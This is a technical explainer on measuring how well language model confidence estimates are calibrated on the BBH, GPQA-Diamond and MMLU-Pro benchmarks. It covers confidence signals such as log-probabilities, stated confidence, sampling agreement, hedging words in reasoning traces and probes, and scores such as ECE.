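# Measuring the calibration of language model confidence on BBH, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro

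## Confidence, calibration and the three benchmarks

A language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It will answer almost any question, and its wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones. A reliable estimate of the probability that each answer is correct would therefore be useful. Calibration is how closely such estimates match how often the answers turn out to be right. Researchers measure it mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with official answers. BBH, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro are three common choices for models that reason in several steps.

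Suppose a model has to answer this multiple-choice question: if a piston halves the volume of a fixed amount of an ideal gas at constant temperature, does the pressure (A) halve, (B) stay the same, (C) double or (D) quadruple? The model answers C and gives 0.9 as its confidence, a number from 0 to 1 offered as the probability that the answer is correct. The benchmark's answer key also lists C, so an evaluator records a correctness label of 1 (an incorrect answer would get 0).

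This single result gives almost no evidence about whether 0.9 was the right confidence. A correct answer is compatible with 0.9, but also with 0.6 and 0.99. If the model had picked D, that would also have been compatible with 0.9, since one in ten answers at that level should be wrong. Calibration is agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence, so measuring it requires many answers. If about 90 of 100 answers given with a confidence of 0.9 are correct, the model is well calibrated at that level; if only 70 are, it is overconfident by 0.2.

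Calibration also depends on the set of questions, so a claim that a model is calibrated is incomplete unless it specifies which questions were used. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 0.9 confidence, half in chemistry and half in physics, and gets all 50 chemistry questions right but only 40 of the physics ones. It is perfectly calibrated over the whole set, with 90 correct out of 100, but it is overconfident by 0.1 on physics and underconfident by the same amount on chemistry.

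Discrimination, a separate property from calibration, is how well a model's confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example of calibration without discrimination. A model that is right 80% of the time and attaches 0.8 to every answer has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. A model can also discriminate perfectly and be poorly calibrated. If it attaches 0.99 to six correct answers and 0.95 to four incorrect ones, every correct answer ranks above every incorrect one, but the average confidence of about 0.97 is far above the accuracy of 0.6.

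Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with an existing method that rewards correct answers and penalises the distance between stated confidence and outcome. Calibration error fell during training, but discrimination did not improve. The training mostly shifted the model's confidence among a few values, which brought its average confidence closer to its accuracy without separating right answers from wrong ones.

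Discrimination matters when a system may decline to answer. The system sorts its answers by confidence, keeps those at the top and withholds the rest. The share of questions kept is the coverage, and the accuracy on them is the selective accuracy. The sorting can use any quantity that ranks answers by how likely they are to be correct, even one that isn't a probability. Such a quantity is called a signal. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) builds a signal partly by counting hedging words such as "maybe" in the text a model writes before its answer, and combines it with the confidence the model states. With seven models on the three benchmarks, the paper's rule reached 89.7% selective accuracy at 71% coverage, a gain of 9.2 points in accuracy.

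A system can use confidence to decide when to abstain or pass a question to a person. It can also use confidence to choose between models, keeping a cheap model's answer when confidence is high and calling a more expensive model when it is low. A rule like "send everything below 0.8 to a human" needs calibration as well as discrimination if a confidence of 0.8 is to mean an 80% chance of being correct.

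### Answers that come at the end of a long text

If a model has to answer the gas question immediately with a single letter, the task is close to ordinary classification, such as sorting photographs into cats and dogs. At each step, a model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. The probabilities it gives A, B, C and D when it answers can be used as its confidence in each option.

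Before answering, a reasoning model writes a long text, called the reasoning trace, in which it works towards the answer. Its developers have trained it to do this, typically by rewarding attempts that end in a correct result. The trace can run to thousands of tokens. The program usually draws each token at random according to the computed probabilities, so the trace could have gone differently at many points, and the final answer depends on the path it took.

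In one BBH task, for example, several people each hold an object, the question describes a series of swaps, and the model must work out who ends up with what. A mistake in the second swap can make the answer wrong even if the model tracks every later swap correctly. The model has usually stated a result in its reasoning trace before it writes the final letter, so the probability of that letter may be close to 1 even though the real uncertainty lay in a step several hundred tokens earlier.

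Asking the same question repeatedly reveals some of that uncertainty. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, had each model write ten traces per question. One warning sign in their error detector is low word overlap between the last steps of those traces, which suggests that the attempts reached different conclusions.

The correctness label usually covers only the final answer. A trace can contain a mistake and still end on the right answer, or be sound until an error in the last line. There is also evidence that sound reasoning and correct answers are less closely connected than one might expect. In *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) gave Codex, an older OpenAI model, worked examples with deliberately nonsensical reasoning but correct answers. Averaged over BBH, Codex did nearly as well with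 these as with valid examples, and better than with examples without reasoning. The experiment tested only one model and changed only the examples in the prompt, so it does not show that the model's own traces were invalid. It is still a reason to read confidence on these benchmarks as confidence in the answer, not in the reasoning behind it.

### BBH

BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) is a subset of BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks that researchers built to test what models could and could not do. In 2022, Mirac Suzgun and ten colleagues selected the tasks on which models still did worse than people, to find out whether written step-by-step reasoning would close the gap.

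Schaeffer and colleagues list the filters Suzgun's team used to select the tasks in BBH. The team dropped tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples, or no measured human performance, and kept only those with multiple-choice or exact-match scoring. They then removed every task on which the best reported model already beat the average human rater, which left 23. Some are language puzzles, such as working out a date from a description, and others are closer to small algorithms, such as evaluating a logical expression. Written reasoning helped Codex beat the average human rater on 17 of the 23 tasks.

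BBH has 23 tasks, but its data comes in 27 files. *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover* (2025) attributes the difference to tasks with several versions. The object-swapping task and a logical-deduction task each have separate files for three, five and seven objects. *BBH* in Inspect Evals, a public library of benchmark code, gives the total as 6,511 questions. All but three files hold 250 questions each, and the others hold 146, 178 and 187.

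BBH mixes answer formats, which matters for confidence. Of its 27 files, 17 are multiple-choice, six offer two options, such as yes and no, and four require a free answer: a number, a sorted list of words, or the brackets that close a sequence. Pandey and colleagues describe all three of their benchmarks as multiple-choice, but that is true of only 23 BBH files, even counting those with two options.

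### GPQA and its Diamond subset

In 2023, David Rein and seven colleagues released GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), a set of questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They designed it for research on how people can supervise AI systems more expert than themselves. This research needs questions with definite answers that clever non-experts cannot look up.

GPQA's questions went through unusually heavy checking, which one of the dataset's makers describes in an NYU blog post. A specialist wrote each question, and a second specialist in the same field tried to answer it. The writer could then revise the question once before another expert attempted it. Three skilled non-experts also tried it, with web access and large bonuses for correct answers, and spent over 35 minutes per question on average. The dataset cost about $120,000 and took roughly two hours of expert time per question.

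Across all the questions the team collected, expert validators chose the writer's answer 65% of the time. The team reviewed the disagreements and found that in a quarter of them the validator had acknowledged or described a mistake of their own, so a disagreement does not always mean the question was bad. Counting those cases as agreement raises the rate to 74%. Non-experts reached 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

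The main GPQA set has 448 questions, and Diamond is a stricter selection of 198. A question qualified for Diamond only if both experts answered it correctly, or if one did and the other made a demonstrable mistake. Zollicoffer and colleagues add the condition that most non-experts got it wrong. The 65% and 34% figures describe the broader collection, although summaries often attach them to Diamond. Diamond selects for expert agreement, so its expert score should be higher.

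Every Diamond question has four options. Inspect Evals' *GPQA* runs each question four times by default, which is sensible because the set is small and a model's answers vary between attempts. The set was meant to be very hard, but the best model on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* now scores 96.3%.

### MMLU-Pro

MMLU-Pro is a rebuilt version of MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects that had become the default test of general knowledge for language models. By mid-2024 the leading models all scored around 86% to 87% on MMLU. In *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) suspected that having only three wrong options made it too easy for models to use shortcuts, that most questions tested recall more than reasoning, and that faulty questions were lowering the top scores.

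MMLU-Pro excludes the easier questions from MMLU. Of the 13,937 original questions, it drops the 5,886 that more than four of eight small models answered correctly. It then adds problems from a science and engineering website and from TheoremQA and SciBench, two existing sets of university-level problems. The mix varies a lot by subject. Law and history questions come entirely from MMLU, while about 93% of the engineering questions come from the website.

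Next they used GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, to write additional wrong options and bring each question up to ten. A new "wrong" option may be right, however. Human experts checked the answers and discarded unsuitable questions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then searched the options for ones that might be correct, and the experts reviewed those it flagged and deleted any that were. As a result, only 83% of the questions still have ten options, and the average is 9.47. The finished benchmark has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects.

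Written reasoning raises scores far more on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, the benchmark it was rebuilt from. GPT-4o, the strongest model in the original tests, scored 53.5% on MMLU-Pro when it answered directly and 72.6% when it reasoned first. On MMLU, reasoning first raised its score by 1.5 points.

### Formats and chance scores

| Benchmark | Questions | Answer format | Options per question | Chance score |
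|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 6,511 (23 tasks in 27 files) | 17 files multiple-choice, 6 two-option, 4 free answer | Varies by file | 50% on two-option files, near 0 on free answers |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | Multiple-choice | 4 | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | Multiple-choice | 10 for 83% of questions, 9.47 on average | About 11% |

To be well calibrated, a model that is purely guessing should state a confidence equal to the chance score, which is 0.25 on Diamond, 0.5 on a yes-or-no question in BBH, and about 0.1 on most of MMLU-Pro. A stated confidence of 0.5 can therefore reflect a pure guess on one question and substantial knowledge on another.

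Published results on these benchmarks do not always cover the same questions. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) uses all 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro. Pandey and colleagues used all of GPQA-Diamond but sampled 300 questions each from BBH and MMLU-Pro, and Zollicoffer and colleagues used only the object-swapping task from BBH.

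## Getting a confidence value from a multi-step answer

A confidence signal for an answer can come from five sources: its token probabilities, the confidence the model states when asked, the agreement between repeated attempts, the text of the reasoning trace, and the numbers the network computes internally. The choice is often limited by access, because companies that sell reasoning models over the internet usually return only text, and some return a summary of the trace instead of the trace itself. The table draws mostly on an overview by Pandey and colleagues.

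| Signal | Access needed | Cost beyond the answer itself |
|---|---|---|
| Option log-probabilities | Token probabilities | Almost none; one short call if read at a checkpoint |
| Verbalized confidence | Text | A few tokens or one short call |
| Sampling agreement | Text | A full attempt for every extra sample |
| Semantic entropy | Text, plus a model that compares meanings | A full attempt for every extra sample, plus the comparisons |
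| Length or wording of the trace | Trace or summary | Almost none |
| Path of the trace through an embedding space | Trace, plus an embedding model | Small per trace, but the version described here uses four traces |
| Token probabilities step by step | Token probabilities for the whole trace | Small, after training on marked answers |
| Probe on internal states | The model's internal activations | Small, after training on marked answers |

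### Option log-probabilities

When a model answers a multiple-choice question immediately, an evaluator can read the log-probability of each option letter, convert these to probabilities and rescale them to add up to 1. Suppose the model gives 0.01 to A, 0.05 to B, 0.90 to C and 0.03 to D on the gas question. The other 0.01 goes to tokens that aren't options, so the log-probability confidence in C is 0.90 divided by 0.99, or about 0.91. The method works less well for free answers, because the probability is split between different ways of writing the same number or list.

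This is a good signal for models that answer without reasoning. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested four such models on 500 science and technology questions from MMLU-Pro. AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher signal than a randomly chosen incorrect one, was between 0.67 and 0.80, compared with 0.5 for a useless signal.

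After a long trace, the same reading tells an evaluator much less, because the reasoning has usually settled the answer before the model writes the final letter. The overall chance that the model answers C is a sum over all the traces it could have written:

P(C | question) = Σ P(trace | question) × P(C | question, trace)

The log-probability of the final letter measures only how likely that letter is given the one trace the model wrote. Suppose seven traces in ten lead to C and three lead to D, and the final letter of each trace has a probability of 0.99. An evaluator will read 0.99 every time, whether the answer is right or wrong. The uncertainty between C and D lies in which trace the model writes, so the final letter's probability doesn't reflect it. Log-probabilities are called saturated when the corresponding probabilities cluster near 1 in this way.

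Kumaran's workaround was to cut each trace at 95% of its length, give it back to the model with an instruction to state its current answer, and record the probability of each option. He then took the probability of the option the model had eventually chosen and adjusted it by temperature scaling, a correction with one fitted parameter. This method requires a provider that exposes token probabilities, and the necessary data were available for only two of his four reasoning models, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 235B.

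The right place to cut depends on the benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, the leading option already had an average probability above 0.99 at the 95% point, so most of the saturation remained. Gemini's AUROC was still 0.74 or 0.79 (the paper gives both figures), because AUROC depends only on how the values rank, and 0.999 still ranks above 0.99. Qwen3's AUROC was 0.54, barely better than chance.

On SuperGPQA-hard, a set of difficult graduate-level questions, the checkpoint came too early. Gemini had often not settled on an answer by the 95% point, and the reading there had an AUROC of about 0.52. Kumaran moved the checkpoint to the end of the trace, which raised the AUROC only to 0.58. The same checkpoint can therefore be too late on one benchmark and too early on another, so an evaluator has to check the model's traces.

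### Verbalized confidence

Asking the model for its confidence takes little compute and works through any text interface. Pandey and colleagues told each model to end its answer with a confidence from 0 to 100%. Kumaran asked in a separate call and showed the model the question, its answer and any reasoning trace. His main scale had ten labelled levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", which he converted to values between 0.05 and 0.95. Because the scale stops at 0.95, a model that is right 99% of the time when it answers "Almost certain" will look underconfident by 0.04.

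Models often state values that bunch together at the top of the scale. Kumaran also asked his non-reasoning models for a number from 0 to 100. Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, gave a usable number on 296 of the 500 MMLU-Pro questions, and on 292 of those the number was 100. It was right on 60% of them. The numbers varied too little to rank its answers, and their AUROC was 0.50. The labelled scale reached 0.64 with the same model, so results for verbalized confidence depend on how the model is asked as well as on the model.

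### Sampling agreement and semantic entropy

An evaluator measures sampling agreement by asking the model the same question several times and taking the share of attempts that end in the same answer. This measure is coarse when there are few attempts. Four attempts allow only the values 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so many answers get the same confidence value.

Semantic entropy uses the whole spread of answers. It first groups answers with the same meaning, usually with the help of a second language model, and then computes

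H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of attempts in each group. If all attempts agree, H is 0. Seven answers of one kind and three of another give 0.61. Seven of one kind and three that all differ from each other give 0.94, although the leading answer has an agreement of 0.7 in both cases. On multiple-choice questions the option letters already define the groups, so the comparison of meanings adds little.

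Ten attempts cost about ten times as much as one. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of ten attempts at a GPQA-Diamond question at about 3 cents with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 9 cents with Claude Sonnet 4.6, at May 2026 prices. Running the whole benchmark this way with Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs about $18. That is affordable for a study, but a tenfold increase in cost is a serious obstacle for a service that answers millions of questions.

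Sampling agreement and semantic entropy fail as confidence measures when attempts share a mistake. If a model misreads the question the same way in every attempt, it reaches the same wrong answer each time, and both measures indicate certainty.

### The chance of solving a question and the chance that an answer is right

A confidence of 0.7 can mean either the chance that the model solves a question when it attempts it or the chance that one particular answer is correct. Suppose again that seven attempts in ten end in C and three in D, and that C is correct. The model's solve rate on this question is 0.7, but 0.7 is a bad confidence for an attempt that ended in D, because D is wrong.

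If an evaluator asks for a confidence value before the model has reasoned, there is no answer to judge yet, so the value should estimate the solve rate, which is the probability that the model will answer the question correctly on a given attempt. The evaluator can test this estimate against the share of correct answers over several fresh attempts. The solve rate is also needed to decide whether to send a question to a cheap model or an expensive one.

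Once the model has answered, a useful confidence value estimates how likely that answer is to be correct. It can now use evidence from the trace, such as a failed check or a step that contradicts an earlier one. Ideally, it would be high for the seven attempts that ended in C and low for the three that ended in D. An estimate of the solve rate cannot distinguish them because it gives all ten attempts the same value.

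Semantic entropy has the same limitation, since an evaluator computes it once for the whole group of attempts. Sampling agreement distinguishes between the answers, giving C 0.7 and D 0.3, but it matches the solve rate only when the answer is correct. If all ten attempts end in D and D is wrong, the agreement is 1 and the solve rate is 0.

The two targets become nearly the same if the model always picks the most probable token instead of sampling, because repeated attempts then come out nearly identical and the solve rate on any question is close to 0 or 1. Kumaran ran his non-reasoning models this way but used sampling for his reasoning models.

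A benchmark with one attempt per question can hide the difference between the targets. Hard questions produce most of the errors, so a signal that detects only question difficulty will still rank many correct answers above incorrect ones. Coverage, one of the signals tested by Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, doesn't use the trace or answer under test. A second model proposes possible answers to the question, and a third checks whether the correct one is among them. On GPQA-Diamond, Coverage had a median AUROC of 0.75 across three models, against 0.74 for a signal that did use the traces.

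To compute Coverage, the third model needs the correct answer, which nobody has when a system is in use. The paper's headline result, a median AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.71 for agreement over eight attempts, comes from a combination that includes Coverage, so it does not show what a deployed system could achieve.

To test whether a signal can be used to judge individual answers, an evaluator would have to compare correct and incorrect attempts at the same question. None of the studies described here breaks down its main results this way.

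### SELFDOUBT: hedging and checking in the trace

The hedging words that *SELFDOUBT* counts are only half of its trace signal. Pandey and colleagues also count signs of checking, such as "recheck" and "verifying", to see whether the model resolved its doubts. They then compute the hedge-to-verify ratio:

number of hedges / (number of checking expressions + 1)

The added 1 avoids division by zero when a trace contains no checks. Six hedges with two checks give a ratio of 2, while six hedges with no checks give 6. A trace without hedges scores 0 however many checks it contains. A high ratio is meant to indicate doubt that appears in the trace but is not followed up.

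The words that signal doubt differ between models, so each model gets its own lists. The paper first asked four models, five times each, for words that express uncertainty and words that express checking, and kept those that came up consistently. It then took 90 traces from the model under test and collected phrases of up to three words that occurred in at least nine of them. An embedding model, which turns text into vectors so that similar meanings lie close together, sorted these phrases into hedges, checks and neither. The procedure uses no answers marked right or wrong, but the sorting thresholds were set by inspection for each model.

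The full SELFDOUBT score is the model's stated confidence minus the ratio, with each first converted to the number of standard deviations from its mean. Suppose the ratio averages 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and stated confidence averages 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.10. An answer with a ratio of 1 and a stated confidence of 0.95 then scores 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. The score is not a probability, so measuring its calibration would require first converting it into one.

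Pandey and colleagues had full traces from four of their seven models (Qwen3 4B and 14B, and GPT-OSS 20B and 120B). They had only the providers' summaries for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

SELFDOUBT was compared with stated confidence, trace length, a combination of the two, and semantic entropy over ten attempts. Two other ten-attempt methods, which measure how far apart the answers lie in an embedding space, did worse, with average AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.64. The comparison did not include a log-probability method because the service that ran most of the models did not supply token probabilities consistently.

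The table shows the paper's per-model results averaged for each benchmark. The AUROC averages use all seven models. The averages for mean selective accuracy, which is the accuracy on kept answers averaged over all coverage levels, use the four models with full traces.

| Signal | AUROC: BBH | AUROC: GPQA-Diamond | AUROC: MMLU-Pro | Mean selective accuracy: BBH | Mean selective accuracy: GPQA-Diamond | Mean selective accuracy: MMLU-Pro |
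|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELFDOUBT | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 96% | 82% | 92% |
| Trace length + stated confidence | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 95% | 81% | 89% |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio alone | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 95% | 81% | 91% |
| Stated confidence | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 95% | 76% | 90% |
| Semantic entropy, ten attempts | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 94% | 82% | 92% |
| Trace length | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 92% | 80% | 87% |

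SELFDOUBT clearly improves on stated confidence, and it matches or beats semantic entropy with about a tenth of the compute. It had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 17 of the 21 combinations of model and benchmark, and the overall difference was statistically significant.

SELFDOUBT's advantage over the simple combination of trace length and stated confidence is much less certain. It won 12 of the 21 comparisons, but its average lead of 0.014 was not significant, and it scored lower on GPQA-Diamond. The size of its starting word lists was also chosen by AUROC on these same benchmarks, and other sizes scored up to 0.009 lower. Halving the sorting thresholds or raising them by half reduced its average from 0.79 to about 0.77, slightly below the simple combination.

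The word lists seem to carry over to new material. When they were built from traces on MuSR, a separate reasoning benchmark, average AUROC fell by only 0.003 for six of the models. It fell by 0.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose summaries contain little that the method can use. On BBH, that model's trace length alone reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.64 for SELFDOUBT.

Combining signals also lowers AUROC when one of them is weak. Qwen3 4B's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.64 on MMLU-Pro. The hedge-to-verify ratio alone had an AUROC of 0.80 there, and adding the stated confidence lowered it to 0.77.

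In the paper, 1,384 of 5,455 answers had no hedging in their traces, and 96.1% of those were correct by the benchmarks' marking, compared with about 80% of all answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 425 of 797 answers had no hedging, and 98.1% of those were correct. For Grok 4.1 Fast, 406 of 798 had no hedging, and 94.8% of those were correct. For GPT-OSS 120B, 205 of 798 had no hedging, and 96.6% of those were correct.

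The rule was far less useful for other models. Qwen3 4B produced only 31 traces without hedging, 28 of which led to correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced seven, four of which led to correct answers. Accepting every answer whose trace has no hedging would therefore cover about half of Claude's answers and almost none of Gemini's.

Claude and Grok together supply 60% of the answers without hedging, and the study had only summaries of their reasoning traces. A summary can leave out a "maybe" from the original trace, so part of the result may depend on how the provider writes summaries. If a provider changed its summary style, the signal could change even though the model's reasoning stayed the same. A prompt that discourages hedging could have a similar effect, but the study did not test this.

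### Signals from the path of the trace

The main confidence signal in Boubnovski Martell and colleagues' study is how close the text near the end of a trace is to each answer option. They gave the model a question without its options and collected four traces. They split each trace into overlapping windows of 30 words and used an embedding model to turn each window into a vector. They measured how close the second-to-last window was to the text of each option, averaged this over the four traces, and picked the nearest option. A formula with one fitted parameter assigned higher confidence the closer that option was relative to the others.

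On GPQA-Diamond, the geometric signal had an AUROC of 0.71 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agreement over four attempts had AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.75, so the geometric signal offered little or no gain. These AUROCs are also not strictly comparable, because the geometric signal scores the option it selects, which may differ from the answer most attempts gave. The Gemini result covers only the 117 of 198 questions for which a short answer could be extracted from all four traces.

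The paper uses the second-to-last window because the last one was expected to restate the model's answer, right or wrong. With Claude on GPQA-Diamond, the option nearest to the last window was correct only 22% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. Restating the answer can't fully explain this result. Claude's most common answer over four attempts was right about 70% of the time, so a window that simply restated Claude's answers should have pointed to the correct option far more often. On MMLU-Pro and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the last window did point towards the correct option.

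In *Confidence over Time*, Mao, Venkat and colleagues (2026) divide the model's trace into steps and average the token probabilities within each one, which gives a sequence such as 0.9, 0.7, 0.85. They then describe patterns in these sequences with temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how something changes over time. For example, a pattern might require confidence to stay above 0.6 throughout. The sequence above satisfies this with a margin of 0.1, because its lowest value is 0.7.

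A search over labeled answers finds the patterns that best separate correct reasoning traces from incorrect ones. A small neural network adjusts the thresholds to each question, and a final formula converts the margins relative to those thresholds into a confidence value. The patterns for incorrect reasoning were more similar across benchmarks than those for correct reasoning.

On BBH, the method had a much lower expected calibration error (ECE) than averaging the token probabilities. ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. It fell from 0.339 to 0.052 for Qwen3-8B, from 0.209 to 0.039 for Gemma-3-12B and from 0.510 to 0.012 for Llama-3-8B. But the method, unlike the plain average, had learned from marked BBH answers, and any correction fitted on the same answers might achieve some of this gain.

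The method looks less impressive on the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome. It scored 0.224, 0.189 and 0.232 for the three models, while a constant confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25. For Qwen3-8B, asking the model to evaluate its own answer gave a slightly better score of 0.217. In a separate comparison of different numbers of patterns, the AUROC was only about 0.62. The method seems to have brought confidence close to average accuracy without separating right answers from wrong ones very well.

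Mao and colleagues' comparison with a rival method based on internal states is unreliable. They list an ECE of 0.995 and a Brier score of 0.001 for that method with Gemma-3-12B on BBH. Under the standard definitions, the Brier score can't be smaller than the square of the ECE, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong.

### Probes, abstention and what stated confidence tracks

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something, such as whether an answer is correct, from a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Training one requires answers marked correct or incorrect and access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models. Once trained, a probe adds very little computation.

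Kumaran used probes in a larger study of what stated confidence measures. In the first phase of the experiment, the model answered a question and then stated its confidence in a separate call. In the second, it saw the question and its answer again and had to choose between giving the answer to a user and abstaining. The prompt in the first phase did not mention this choice.

Kumaran then tested how well each signal from the first phase predicted whether the answer was correct and whether the model would later abstain. If stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness, one might expect it to predict both about equally well. His main measure was the AUROC for abstention minus the AUROC for correctness. The table gives his MMLU-Pro results, with stated confidence on the labelled scale.

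| Model | Log-probability confidence: AUROC for correctness | Stated confidence: AUROC for correctness | Stated confidence: abstention minus correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.67 | 0.60 | +0.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B, no reasoning | 0.80 | 0.64 | +0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.62 | +0.14 |
| Qwen3 235B, no reasoning | 0.71 | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.74 or 0.79 | 0.68 | +0.05 |
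| Qwen3 235B, reasoning | 0.54 | 0.69 | +0.18 |
| Kimi K2 Think, reasoning | Not available | 0.58 | +0.18 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, reasoning | Not available | 0.78 | +0.19 |

Without reasoning, log-probability confidence predicted correctness better than stated confidence for all four models. With reasoning, stated confidence did better in four of the seven combinations of reasoning model and benchmark where Kumaran had both signals. Gemini's figures are rough because it got 94% of the MMLU-Pro questions right, which left only about 30 mistakes.

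Stated confidence predicted abstention better than it predicted correctness for every model in the table. The gap averaged 0.16 across all models, benchmarks and ways of asking, while for log-probability confidence it was close to zero. The original instructions for the abstention decision urged caution and warned that some questions had no correct option. Without that warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on factual questions fell from 72% to 35%, but the gap remained.

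Stated confidence can predict abstention better than correctness even when it is a genuine estimate of correctness. If the estimate is noisy and the model abstains whenever the estimate falls below some threshold, stated confidence will predict abstention perfectly but correctness only imperfectly. Correctness is also harder to predict in principle, since some correct answers are lucky guesses.

Kumaran tried to rule this explanation out for the non-reasoning models. He removed the part of stated confidence that log-probability confidence could explain, then tested what the remainder predicted. If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should be mostly noise. It predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (median AUROC 0.49). Stated confidence therefore seems to carry some information about whether the model will keep its answer or abstain,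 separate from whether the answer is right.

This argument assumes that log-probability confidence is a good proxy for the evidence behind an answer, which is plausible for models that answer immediately. The argument is much weaker for reasoning models, whose log-probabilities saturate. Kumaran found the same gap in 15 of 16 combinations of reasoning model and benchmark, but the benign explanation is harder to rule out for those models.

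The probe results support the same conclusion. Kumaran trained probes on Gemma 4's activations just after it answered a set of factual questions, before it saw the abstention prompt. One probe predicted the later decision to abstain with an AUROC of 0.94. Another, trained to predict whether the answer was correct, reached only 0.66, about the same as the model's stated and log-probability confidence combined. Probes on the activations at the end of the question, before the options and the answer, reached 0.68 for abstention and 0.53 for correctness. Most of the information that predicted abstention therefore appeared only once the model had an answer.

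He also pushed Gemma 4's activations in the direction associated with low stated confidence, which made the model abstain more often. This happened even after he removed the part of that direction shared with log-probability confidence. The result is evidence that the internal state behind stated confidence influences the decision to abstain, although he ran this test on only one model.

A stated confidence of 95% is therefore better evidence that a model will keep its answer rather than abstain than that the answer is correct. Stated confidence is still informative about correctness, and it was quite informative for GPT-OSS 120B on MMLU-Pro. But a system that lets a model abstain and then filters the remaining answers by stated confidence is partly applying the same test twice. A signal from another source, such as agreement between attempts, is more likely to catch errors in the answers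 the model keeps.

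## Scoring calibration

Every calibration score is computed from a confidence for each answer and an outcome, which is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if not. The table shows ten made-up example answers. Seven are correct, so accuracy is 0.70, while mean confidence is 0.809.

| Answer | Confidence | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.0025 |
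| 3 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.8100 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.0400 |
| 7 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.0400 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.4900 |
| 9 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.1600 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.2500 |
| Mean | 0.809 | 0.70 | 0.181 |

The simplest score is mean confidence minus accuracy, which is 0.109 here. A positive value means overconfidence and a negative one means underconfidence. However, opposite errors cancel, as they did in the earlier example with physics and chemistry.

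*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) compares this to a weather forecaster whose average forecast matches the overall share of rainy days. Full calibration, which the paper credits to the statistician A. P. Dawid (1982), is much stricter because the match must hold at every level of confidence.

### Reliability diagrams and ECE

A model may give only a few answers at any exact level of confidence, so evaluators group answers with similar confidence into bins. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against the bin's mean confidence. Every point lies on the diagonal if the model is perfectly calibrated, and points fall below it where the model is overconfident.

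ECE reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Studies commonly use 10 or 15 bins of equal width. With ten bins, the invented answers fill six of them:

| Bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
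|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9, up to 1.0 | 3 | 0.963 | 1.00 | 0.037 | 0.011 |
| Above 0.8, up to 0.9 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.080 |
| Above 0.7, up to 0.8 | 2 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| Above 0.6, up to 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.070 |
| Above 0.5, up to 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.040 |
| Above 0.4, up to 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.050 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.291, but that figure depends heavily on the bins. A confidence of exactly 0.90 lies on a boundary, and the table puts it in the lower bin. Putting boundary values in the upper bin instead gives an ECE of 0.269. Using five bins instead of ten gives an ECE of 0.109.

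The drop to 0.109 happens because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, sampling noise aside, grouping can hide calibration error but never add to it. The lowest value any grouping can give is the overall gap between mean confidence and accuracy, which is 0.109 here.

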